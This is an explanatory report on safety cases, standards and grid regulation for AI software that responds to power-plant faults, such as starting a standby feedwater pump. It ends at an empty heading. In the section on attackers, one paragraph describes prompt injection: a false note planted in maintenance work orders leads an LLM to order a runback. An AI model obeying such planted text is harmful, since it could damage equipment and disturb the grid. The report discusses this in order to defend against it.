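By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. A unit with two serious pump faults a year would need 1,500 years to accumulate that many demands. A hundred identical units would need 15 years, during which their owners would replace pumps and retrain the model. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 demands.

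Showing that the system fails on no more than 1 in 10 demands takes only about 30 demands without a failure, which five similar units would see in three years. This target is realistic, and it matches the most that IEC 61511 allows to be claimed for an ordinary control system. Any stronger protection has to come from something other than the model.

### What the standards allow

The current software part of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its design techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the guidance as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to justify it to the safety assessor. The entry itself covers only AI that corrects faults in safety-related software, so it does not directly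 address software that starts pumps through the DCS while a separate system provides the protection.

More detailed guidance comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sorts AI by what it does in relation to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the boiler |
|---|---|---|
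| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A neural network decides when to trip the boiler |
| A2 | Works inside that system without making such decisions | A model checks the trip sensors for drift |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | An AI tool helps engineers test the trip logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Software starts the standby pump |
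| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Isolated software drafts maintenance reports |

The pump software fits level C. The report's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as in the calculation above.

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods would reduce the risk enough for class III. Deep-learning models are likely to be class II or III. The report contains no suitable requirements for class III except at level D, so an owner who wants a class III model to start pumps has no recognised way to justify it. The owner could use the model only for advice, or let it diagnose the fault while fixed, conventional logic decides whether to act. Using fixed logic helps only if it is strict enough to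 limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis.

At levels A to C, the report allows only models that finish learning before they enter service. Continuous learning would change the software's behaviour from what engineers tested. The leak detector that kept re-estimating its model of a gas turbine would therefore be unsuitable for deciding when to start a pump.

IEC 61508 is being revised. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the new edition to class I software, to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, and not to class III. According to IEC, voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, an industry group, says it expects publication in early 2027. TR 5469 noted that the fault-correction entry was under review, but IEC's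 list of the main changes to the software part does not include it.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the successor's third part, on examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project summary from Germany's standards body, says the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI. Power plants are likely to need the conventional kind most.

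### Simple safeguards around a complicated model

Designers can avoid the need for 3,000 demands by not relying on the model for safety. The most important safeguard is an independent protection system with its own sensors and logic, which the AI cannot change. For the boiler, this includes the low-water trip and the bearing trip, both of which still work if the software fails completely.

The next safeguard is a fixed list of actions. The software can request "transfer to standby pump" or "run back to 50%", and the DCS ignores anything else. Engineers write and test each sequence in advance, so the model can only choose from these sequences. Engineers can test two sequences far more thoroughly than every command an LLM might write.

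Hard limits restrict when the system can act and how far each action can go. They might allow one runback per shift, at a rate the boiler can tolerate. Limiting each setting separately is often not enough, because two settings can be acceptable alone but harmful together, such as a high fuel flow with a low air flow.

*Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a 395 MW gas turbine. The software searches for efficient settings, but the Mahalanobis distance between those settings and the average in the turbine's records must stay below a set limit. Without the limit, the software could recommend settings that would not work on the real turbine. But the researchers also used the method to estimate settings beyond the turbine's design output. A limit learned from data can therefore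 supplement the equipment's fixed limits but should not replace them.

A simple checker compares each request with the plant's current state. For the pump transfer, it might check that the standby pump is available, its inlet valve is open and both bearing sensors show a rise. An engineer can read and test all these rules, as at Huntly. A separate monitor can check whether the readings resemble the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple range limits are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when there are many inputs, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

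The last safeguard is fallback to conventional control, which must take over early enough to prevent a trip. Suppose a failed transfer makes the boiler's water level fall by 5 mm a second, and conventional control needs 30 seconds to stop the fall. It must take over at least 5 × 30 = 150 mm above the trip level. If the checker waits until the water is close to the trip level, the unit will trip even though the checker correctly detected the problem.

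Suppliers increasingly favour combining AI with deterministic control logic, which always gives the same output for the same input, and leaving final authority with operators. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy argues for this design in POWER. His main example, a group of Norwegian oil and gas platforms, is not due to start production until 2027, so it cannot yet show how well the design works.

Tight limits can also leave the AI with little to do. A fixed rule that starts the standby pump whenever both bearing sensors pass 95 °C would need no training data, and engineers could test it in an afternoon. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, advises owners to consider whether an established technology already meets the need. The pump software is worth its extra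 complexity only if it acts usefully earlier than such a rule or avoids enough unnecessary starts.

### When safeguards fail together

Several safeguards multiply the protection only if they fail independently. Suppose the software proposes a harmful action in 1 of 20 pump faults, and the checker misses 1 in 20 of those proposals. Harmful actions would then get through in 1 of 400 faults. But if a tenth of the harmful proposals come from a bad sensor that the checker also reads, it will miss all of these:

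0.05 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.00725

That is about 1 in 140, nearly three times as many. Better rules for the checker would reduce this only slightly, because most of the remaining failures come from the shared sensor.

The flow meter on the boiler's standby pump might stick at a normal reading while the pump delivers nothing. The software and the checker would then both treat the transfer as successful and let the hot pump slow down. The same kind of error occurred at Milford Haven, where a valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open. A checker that also used the boiler's water level, or the pressure after the pump, could catch the false flow reading. The low-water trip is a further defence only if it does not depend on the same faulty measurement.

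To make shared errors less likely, TR 5469 recommends using different sensors, training data, development teams, hardware and types of AI. For a feedwater pump, a second way of measuring flow is probably more useful than a second neural network.

The fallback itself can be unsafe. Stopping is often the safe choice, but a turbine's bearings need oil while the shaft slows down, so a fallback that cut power to the oil pumps would wreck the bearings. Doing nothing is also unsafe while a bearing is overheating.

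Even returning to ordinary control can cause trouble if it happens partway through an action. If the software disconnects while both pumps share the load, the level control may speed up the pump with the damaged bearing. Engineers therefore need to define a fallback for each step of the transfer and test it by disconnecting the software at that step. Handing the plant to an operator is a safe fallback only if the operator has time to understand what has happened.

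### From recorded faults to live control

Engineers can collect the evidence in stages, each giving the software more opportunity to do harm than the last. The criteria below are examples for the boiler pump, and an owner should set the actual criteria before the trial begins.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed history | Whether the software recognises past faults in time | What its own action would have led to | A permitted choice before the temperature limit in every known pump fault |
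| Simulator with injected faults | Whether the actions work when equipment or sensors fail | Whether the plant behaves like the simulator | No protection trip caused by the software |
| Shadow mode | How often the software would act wrongly on live data | The effects of its actions | No wrong action in six unit-years |
| Approval mode | Whether the actions work on real equipment | How the software performs without a person checking it | 30 successful transfers, with every rejection explained |
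| Limited automatic use | How the software performs alone under narrow conditions | How it handles faults that have not yet occurred | Limits widened one at a time |

Testing the software on old plant records takes little effort, but the records are useful only up to the point where the software would have acted differently from the operator. If the operator tripped the pump and the software would have started the standby pump, the records don't show how the boiler's water level would have changed.

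Engineers can answer that question with a simulator, where they can cause faults at will. With 12 possible faults there are 66 pairs, so testing every pair at five loads takes 330 runs. TR 5469 suggests testing rare but severe events more often than they occur in practice. It stresses that engineers must validate the simulator itself, for example by comparing its results with tests on real equipment. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then using realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, before any trial in the live plant.

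Shadow mode is much better at revealing wrong actions than missed ones. The software could act unnecessarily in any healthy hour, while a real pump fault may occur only twice a year. If the software proposes no wrong actions in six unit-years, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/6 per unit-year, or one wrong action every two years on each unit. Six similar units could supply those unit-years in one year, if their conditions differ enough to count as separate tests.

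In approval mode, the software can run the transfer sequence when plants switch pumps for routine maintenance as well as when faults occur, so the sequence can be tested much more often. Thirty planned transfers test the commands, valves and timing, but not the diagnosis. An unbroken record of approvals is weak evidence that the diagnoses are right, since operators may have stopped checking them.

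Automatic use should begin with the action that is easiest to reverse. At first, the software might only start the standby pump and leave it running without load. In later stages it might transfer the load, and finally order a runback. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems. For this function, the software should lose its authority to act automatically if it acts on a reading that a second sensor contradicts, if a fallback fails, or if its action causes a protection trip. Any operator should be able to switch the software off without giving a reason.

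No power plant appears to have published results from taking fault-response software through all five stages. The closest industrial example is Yokogawa's gradual introduction of its agents at Fadhili, but that involved controlling working equipment, not responding to faults.

### When to test again

Retraining produces a new model, even if its name and screens stay the same. The new model may handle the newest fault better but an older one worse, so the old model's successful responses do not automatically count as evidence for it. Engineers should therefore rerun all the earlier tests, a practice called regression testing. IEC lists new requirements for this practice in the next edition of the software standard.

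Frequent retraining makes this hard. An owner who retrains every month on six units collects only half a unit-year of shadow-mode data for each version, so no version would reach the six unit-years in the table. One solution is to freeze the part that chooses actions and retrain only the fault detector, with a shorter trial each time. Engineers would still have to show that the new detector does not trigger actions more often than the old one or under different conditions.

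An overhaul can invalidate the evidence even if nobody changes the software. A new pump bearing may heat up faster than the old one did, so the 99 °C limit could be too high. After such work, the software should return to shadow or approval mode until engineers have collected new data from the healthy equipment and repeated the timing tests. If a flow meter is replaced, engineers may need to check only its reading and the rules that use it, but if the DCS software is updated, they need to test the commands and fallbacks again.

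TR 5469 recommends planning for such changes during development by listing the events that could trigger a change and the steps to follow. The list should include updates from the AI supplier. An LLM that changes without notice on a supplier's computers is a poor basis for a safety argument, because the plant no longer runs the version its engineers tested.

### Attackers and the path back into the plant

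A safety argument that considers only accidental faults is incomplete, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and disable several safeguards at once. CISA says attacks that use AI will become more common as organisations deploy more AI systems.

CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems a permanent connection back into the plant. This suits advisory software, which can work from a copy of the readings. Software that starts pumps has to send commands, so its owner must accept a risk that advisory software does not create. A gateway can reduce that risk by accepting only the actions on the fixed list and rejecting remote changes to its rules.

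LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. If an LLM uses work orders to diagnose a hot bearing, an attacker with access to the maintenance system but not the control network could add a false note about the standby pump. The LLM might then order a runback. The checker should therefore confirm the pump's state from plant measurements, not from the LLM's summary.

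The guidance concludes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. For AI more generally, it advises owners to limit active control without a person involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice supports giving an LLM no control over the boiler's trips. It does not rule out bounded automatic use of the standby pump, but the owner must justify that use.

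CISA also recommends logging the AI's commands under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's. Contracts should let the owner disable AI features and require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The plant's emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. All of this guidance is voluntary, so an owner who wants these protections must write them into the contract and operating procedures.

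## How automated plant decisions affect the grid, and which rules apply

When software trips a generating unit or rapidly cuts its output, other generators have to replace the lost power within seconds. A safety case for one boiler pump does not cover this effect on the grid. How well the grid copes depends largely on how many megawatts it loses at once.

### What happens when a unit trips

The generators in large gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and Australia. When one unit trips, customers keep drawing the same power. The other generators make up the difference from the energy stored in their spinning shafts, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

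The stored energy is H × S. S is the total rated capacity of the generators turning in step, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that capacity. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it, which explains the 2 in the formula:

initial rate of fall = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the lost generation in megawatts and f₀ is the normal frequency. For a 60 Hz grid with S = 50,000 MW and H = 4 seconds, losing 1,000 MW gives

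1,000 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.15 Hz per second

If five 800 MW units use the same faulty model and it trips them together, the rate is four times as high.

| Loss | Initial rate of fall | Time to reach 59.5 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One 800 MW unit | 0.12 Hz per second | 4.2 seconds |
| 1,000 MW | 0.15 Hz per second | 3.3 seconds |
| Five 800 MW units | 0.6 Hz per second | 0.8 seconds |

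The frequency would take longer to reach 59.5 Hz, because the fall slows as other equipment responds. Governors, the controls that open a turbine's valves when it slows down, raise output within a few seconds, and batteries can respond faster. Other reserve plants then take over for minutes or hours. If these responses are too small or too slow, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, a last resort called load shedding.

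Grid operators usually hold enough fast reserve to cover the largest single loss they consider likely. A reserve of 1,500 MW, for example, would cover the loss of any one of the five units, but losing all five would leave a shortfall of 2,500 MW, and the relays would have to disconnect roughly that much demand.

A runback disturbs the grid less than a trip. If an 800 MW unit runs back to 400 MW over two minutes, other plants have to pick up 200 MW a minute instead of replacing 800 MW at once. A runback that does little harm at three in the morning could contribute to load shedding on a hot evening when every other plant is already running, so software that compares the consequences of different responses needs data on how much reserve the grid has.

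Many grids have less inertia than they used to. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics, which add no inertia unless engineers design them to imitate it. If these sources replaced half the turning generators in the example, S would halve and each loss would make the frequency fall twice as fast.

### One model in many plants

Common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a shared software fault, disables several units together. Reliability engineers often describe it with a beta factor, β, the share of failures that affect every unit at once:

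rate of joint failures = β × failure rate of one unit

The invented figures below compare five units that use separately trained models with five that share one better model.

| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trips per unit | 0.2 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Share that trip all five units (β) | 1% | 20% |
| Trips of a single unit, across all five | 0.99 a year | 0.4 a year |
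| Trips of all five units together | Once in 500 years | Once in 50 years |

The shared model makes half as many mistakes on each unit, so every plant manager would prefer it, but it causes the loss of 4,000 MW ten times as often. A trial at one plant measures only the first row of the table, and no trial would run long enough to include an event that happens once in 50 years. Engineers have to estimate β by identifying what the units have in common.

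A software update is the most obvious way for many plants to go wrong at once, since a supplier can install the same mistake at every plant in one night. Unusual weather could have the same effect, because plants across a region would face it on the same day, when the grid has the least spare capacity. In *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (Lu, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, the Tsinghua University professor Chen Deliang warns that long heatwaves, droughts and periods of little wind or sun leave few historical examples to learn from. Chen calls these the most dangerous conditions for an energy system and the ones in which AI is most likely to be wrong.

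A grid disturbance could also cause the same misdiagnosis at many plants at once. When the frequency falls, governors open valves across the grid, and steam flow, pressure and exhaust temperature all change quickly. A normal-behaviour model trained mostly on steady running may flag these changes as a fault. If the software responds by cutting output, the frequency falls further and readings become abnormal at more plants.

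Adding grid frequency to the model's inputs would help if the model gives small changes enough weight. The Idaho National Laboratory white paper *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequency normally stays within about 0.2 Hz of its target, so a model must treat a drop of that size as a major event. A simpler precaution is to stop the software from ordering trips or runbacks while the frequency is outside its normal range. The protection system would still trip a unit that reached a real limit.

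Owners can also reduce the capacity at risk by installing an update on one unit and waiting several weeks before installing it on the next, and by limiting how much capacity a single version of the model may shut down without approval. With 1,500 MW of reserve, that limit would allow automatic trips at only one of the five units. The other four could still use the model for advice, or for actions that do not reduce output, such as starting a standby pump.

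### Missed faults also cost the grid

Software that never trips a unit by mistake can still harm the grid by missing faults. If a leak is found early, operators can schedule the repair for a weekend when demand is low, but an unnoticed leak may force the unit off at the evening peak. If a missed fault wrecks a turbine, it can be out of service for years.

Conventional power plants in North America are already becoming less dependable, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 *State of Reliability* report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Their forced outage rate rose to 9.2% in 2025, from a historical norm of 7% to 8%. The energy that units were unavailable to produce rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 terawatt-hours for combined-cycle plants. Spread over a year,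 these increases equal the loss of about 4,500 MW of coal capacity and 2,200 MW of combined-cycle capacity. NERC warns that this is shrinking the reserves operators can call on.

These figures are a good reason to improve fault detection, though they do not show how many of the outages earlier warnings would have prevented. They also mean that a mistaken trip does more harm now than when reserves were larger.

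A hidden fault can also weaken the grid before the unit fails. If a worn pump prevents a unit from raising its output, the grid operator may be counting on reserve power that the unit cannot supply. Software that detects the problem helps the grid only if someone tells the grid operator.

### Callide C4

Two recent accidents show how failures at power plants can spread to the grid, although neither involved AI. The first began on 25 May 2021 at Callide C, a coal-fired station in Queensland, Australia, while staff were bringing a new battery charger into service on unit C4. The charger did not maintain the voltage of the unit's battery-backed supply, which collapsed. The unit's main auxiliary supply also failed.

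The two supplies powered the protection system, the pumps that oiled the turbine's bearings and the equipment operators used to monitor the unit. The turbine had stopped producing power, but the generator was still connected, so the grid drove it like a motor. It turned for about half an hour without proper lubrication and then broke apart.

The electrical disturbance that followed tripped other generators and transmission lines. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's investigation, Queensland lost more than 3,000 MW of generation, and customers using about 2,300 MW lost power. Unit C4 did not return to service until 2024.

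Diagnostic software that depended on the same power supply would have failed along with the protection. Software running elsewhere would have received missing or frozen readings, and a frozen reading can look normal because it stays close to the model's last prediction. Even a correct diagnosis might not have been enough, because the unit's circuit breaker also needed power to open, so someone would have had to disconnect C4 from the grid side.

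### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. The European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, traced the collapse to excessive voltage. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected about 355 MW of generation. About 730 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnected about 20 seconds later, followed by about 930 MW of wind and solar in several provinces. In all, roughly 2,000 MW disconnected within 21 seconds.

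Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. The frequency then fell and load shedding began, but disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further. The whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the Granada trip.

The plants had different owners, but most of them disconnected because their protective equipment reacted to the same high voltage. The Spanish government concluded that some disconnected before the voltage was high enough for the rules to allow it. Settings that looked harmless at each plant were dangerous in combination, and machine-learning models with similar training could create the same problem.

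The frequency formula uses only the size of the loss, so it would have given little warning of this blackout. The location of the lost plants and their role in controlling voltage can matter just as much. A limit on how many megawatts one model may shut down is therefore useful, but it does not account for these factors.

### Who answers for the unit

In North America, a plant's duties to the grid do not change when software makes the decision. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a 2024 submission to the US Department of Energy, explains that its reliability standards are mandatory for the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Three organisations share most of the work when a unit loses output:

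| Organisation | Main duty | After software runs a unit back |
|---|---|---|
| Generator operator, the company that runs the plant | Operates the unit and reports what it can produce | Reports the remaining output and how long the limit will last |
| Balancing authority | Matches generation to demand in its area | Calls on reserves or other plants |
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a wider region for dangerous conditions | Checks whether power lines will overload and orders changes if necessary |

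PJM (2026), the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, lists IRO-001 and TOP-001, the standards on operating instructions, among those that apply to generation and transmission facilities. A plant must follow an operating instruction it receives unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

Suppose a reliability coordinator tells the boiler plant to stay at full load during a shortage, while the software is about to run the unit back because it considers a bearing failure 60% likely. The plant can refuse in order to protect its equipment, but these standards do not specify how certain a diagnosis must be to justify refusing. The operator needs to be able to delay the runback long enough to decide and tell the coordinator.

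Some regions add their own requirements. In Texas, a regional standard covers how governors respond to frequency, and certain generators must notify the balancing authority of their service status, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Updates Data Rules for Reliable Power Grid Operations* (2025). If the pump software limited a unit's output in a way that also stopped its governor from responding, the plant might have to report it.

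It is less clear who is responsible when a device that uses AI causes a grid event. Stewart and colleagues note that the equipment manufacturer, the AI supplier, the utility and the operator could all be liable.

### NERC and FERC on AI

NERC took a favourable view of AI in its 2024 comments, listing fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance among the possible uses. It suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, and that AI could adapt protection settings automatically, which would make the protection harder to test. NERC called the list preliminary and based it partly on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information, so the list is weak evidence that any of these uses is safe.

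NERC's November 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, covers the control rooms that run the grid, where operators forecast demand, watch power lines and respond to disturbances. It treats AI as support for those operators. Much of this applies equally to a plant's control room, but the paper sets no requirements for either.

Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, takes a similar position. In a March 2026 presentation, Texas RE's Faruk Dziho described AI as a moderate risk to reliability and a tool that does not replace engineers or operators. Dziho advised companies to have people review AI recommendations and to fit AI into the existing NERC standards.

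The examples in the Texas RE presentation again come from the grid. In one, a model predicted which points on a small network were likely to have abnormal voltage. It was right in 38 of 45 cases (84%) but missed five of the 21 points that were at risk, so an operator who relied on it would have overlooked almost a quarter of them.

The binding action since then has concerned AI as a consumer of electricity. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of the year (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October the proposed standards had passed their final industry ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW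 that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

Data centres can cause the reverse of a generator trip, a sudden drop in demand that pushes the frequency up. The same formula gives the rate. The American Public Power Association reports that data-centre customers cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW twice in 2025. NERC and FERC acted after large losses of this kind. No comparable loss from AI in power plants appears to be on record, and neither organisation appears to have issued a standard specifically for AI that controls a plant.

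General standards still apply, including NERC's cybersecurity standards, which cover computer systems that could affect the grid, whether or not they use AI. In early 2026 FERC approved tighter rules for low-impact systems, including password protection for remote users and intrusion detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. These rules could make it harder for an attacker to reach the pump software, but they would not help detect a badly trained model.

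Another standard, PRC-024, limits when frequency and voltage protection may trip a generator, so that plants stay connected through moderate disturbances. It is unclear how the standard would apply to a learned model that trips a unit after misclassifying a grid disturbance as an equipment fault.

### Ranking the consequences

Stewart and colleagues offer the most systematic way to decide which uses of AI need the most care. They imagined how each use could go wrong, such as an attacker feeding it false sensor data, and ranked the consequences by criteria including safety, the size and length of outages, and equipment damage. They also ranked the consequences of not using AI.

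| Use on the grid | If the AI fails or someone attacks it | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the network | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

The paper covers transmission and distribution, the lines and substations that carry electricity from plants to customers. A power plant owner can use its method, but its rankings may not apply to a plant. Predictive maintenance ranks lowest because a wrong diagnosis usually leads to a maintenance visit that comes too early or too late. If the same diagnosis can trip an 800 MW turbine, the consequences are much closer to those of autonomous control.

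The researchers based the rankings on their own judgment, and they warn that a use with moderate consequences at one company may have high consequences at another. They also list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the main operational risks of AI. An owner who ranks each plant separately would miss this risk.

### What the states are asking

Some US states are still finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission had no findings when it began the inquiry, which Utility Dive called an audit, and said the extent of AI use was unclear.

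The order requires a complete inventory of AI uses and the policies that govern them. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which is broad enough to cover an ordinary normal-behaviour model. Utility Dive's examples mostly concern networks and customers, including predicting outages and inspecting trees near power lines. Separate generating companies own most of New York's large power plants, so the inventories may include little about how AI controls turbines and boilers.

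In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator to review AI, including maintenance technology in power plants, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The petition also covers human oversight and outside suppliers, but it does not itself impose duties on plants.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies more directly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The Act describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

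A model that decides when to trip a boiler would probably qualify, while one that only improves fuel efficiency probably would not. The pump software is harder to classify because it starts a standby pump partly to prevent damage, but a separate protection system provides the final safeguard. An owner would need to settle the software's classification with the supplier before buying it.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. A plant that uses one must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

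The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the start of these duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Plants that retrain their models will therefore need to know when retraining counts as a significant change.

### China's action plan

In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, National Energy Administration and two other government bodies issued an action plan for AI and energy to support each other's development, Lu reports. In August China published national guidance documents on how to evaluate large AI models for the power industry and what technical requirements the models should meet.

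Chinese plants already use AI control systems. Lu reports that AI controls flue-gas treatment on unit 6 of the Pingwei power plant in Anhui, with up to 99% of control automatic, though this is routine control rather than fault response.

Lu also describes how the control centre of Sichuan's grid company has staff check AI forecasts against other methods, recent performance and similar past weather. An independent system must verify the core calculations for electricity trading and grid operation.

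### What binds a plant today

As of December 2026, the position for a gas- or coal-fired plant is roughly as follows.

| Rule or document | Does it bind a plant today? |
|---|---|
| NERC reliability and cybersecurity standards | Yes, if the plant is large enough to be registered, with or without AI |
| NERC's 2024 white paper, Texas RE's advice and Idaho National Laboratory's rankings | No |
| FERC's 2026 order on data centres | No, because it concerns electricity demand |
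| New York's order | Only through a utility that must report its AI systems |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Not until 2 December 2027 |
| China's action plan and guidance documents | The plan sets national policy and the guidance is voluntary, though state-owned companies have strong reasons to follow both |

None of these rules fully covers one model running in many plants. NERC's method for deciding how strictly to protect a computer system comes closest. It applies stricter cybersecurity rules to a shared system at a single plant if that system could affect 1,500 MW or more of generation within 15 minutes, and it sets a similar threshold for control centres that run several plants.

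Five 800 MW units at one site would easily exceed that threshold if they shared the software. If the units were at separate sites, with different owners and their own copies of the same model, each could fall below it, even though a faulty update would still remove 4,000 MW from the grid. Each owner might comply with every rule without knowing that the other four used the same model. The supplier would know, but NERC's standards apply to the companies that own and operate the plants.

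## Which decisions operators should keep

No binding rule for gas- or coal-fired plants currently specifies which actions their software may take without approval, so the owner has to decide. Much of the available advice comes from companies that sell control systems, and they disagree with each other.

### What suppliers and engineers recommend

The simplest position is that a person should approve every action. Emerson (2026) promises that operators "always retain command" and that its agents act only with human approval. The promise covers only the agents, and the plant's protection system still trips machines without approval. The promise is also good marketing, because it reassures operators who distrust automation and leaves the customer's staff responsible for each action. Emerson plans another 28 agents, so those staff may have many more recommendations to judge.

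Siemens Energy emphasizes conventional control. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, Larson (2026) reports the view of Mark Robens, who works at the company, that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data. His colleague Gerhard Koch gives reasons for a similar view in POWER's *No Boots on Deck?*. It does no harm if an AI words a report differently each time, but the same variability is a risk in a process plant. When an offshore oil field shuts down or starts up, its pumps and compressors must do so in an exact order, and one wrong step can lose as much as a week of production. Siemens Energy supplies control systems, so it gains if customers buy those before AI. The argument is still sound, because interlocks, fixed action lists and fallbacks all depend on working conventional controls.

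Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, which also sells automation, recommends that AI begin by giving advice that engineers and operators check, then take over one control loop at a time as they come to trust it, according to POWER. This approach suits ordinary control loops, which make enough adjustments in a month to test the software substantially, but it suits fault response much less well because faults are so rare. Wafi mentions an oil company whose AI cut trips in one processing unit by 25%, but POWER doesn't give the number of trips or the period covered.

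The Chinese engineers whom Lu interviewed for Xinhua want independent checks. Liu Youbo, a professor of electrical engineering at Sichuan University, points out that an office worker can ask an AI to redo a bad answer, while a power system tolerates few errors. Liu would put every AI plan through engineering calculations, a simulation and a human review. Lu's article is mainly about forecasting and running the grid, where staff often have time to check a plan. Plant operators may have only minutes to respond to a hot bearing. A computer can repeat a calculation in seconds, so that check is easier to apply in a power plant than human review.

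### The ISA briefing's bright line

A working group hosted by the International Society of Automation tried to set a fixed limit. Its briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), separates generative AI, such as large language models, from other machine learning, and ranks control systems by how much harm their failure could cause.

| Criticality of the system | Examples | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
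|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Nuclear safety systems, control systems that NERC rates high-impact | Guides the operator but takes no action itself | May act autonomously |
| Middle | Systems that NERC rates medium-impact | Informs the operator, who decides | May act autonomously |
| Lowest | Systems that NERC rates low-impact, the non-safety parts of a nuclear plant | May take limited actions itself | May act fully autonomously |

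The briefing draws its "bright line" between the top two rows, although generative AI needs a human decision in both. It calls the person who makes that decision the "command broker".

The group's main reason is that an LLM may respond differently to the same readings on different occasions, so engineers cannot test it as they would test a relay. Other machine learning can be deterministic, according to the briefing, but a deterministic model can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake whenever the same readings occur. The briefing also acknowledges that machine learning may keep adjusting itself in use, which would make earlier tests less relevant. The technical report TR 5469 is stricter on both points.

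The categories fit power plants badly. A single 800 MW unit is well below NERC's 1,500 MW threshold for stricter protection, so its controls would probably fall in the lowest row, where an LLM may take some actions by itself. Yet the unit's turbine could still kill someone if it broke apart. NERC's ratings measure harm to the grid, so an owner who used them alone would overlook harm inside the plant.

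The participants included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other suppliers, as well as NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing does not represent ISA's official position. Suppliers already sell machine learning for control systems, and the proposed boundary would leave those products largely unrestricted.

The briefing also describes an older and more useful approach. When digital controls became too complex to verify completely, engineers enclosed some of the most critical ones within a simpler logic device that they could test fully. An owner can do the same with any kind of AI. It then matters less whether the model is an LLM than whether the logic around it can block every dangerous command.

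### When approval protects the plant

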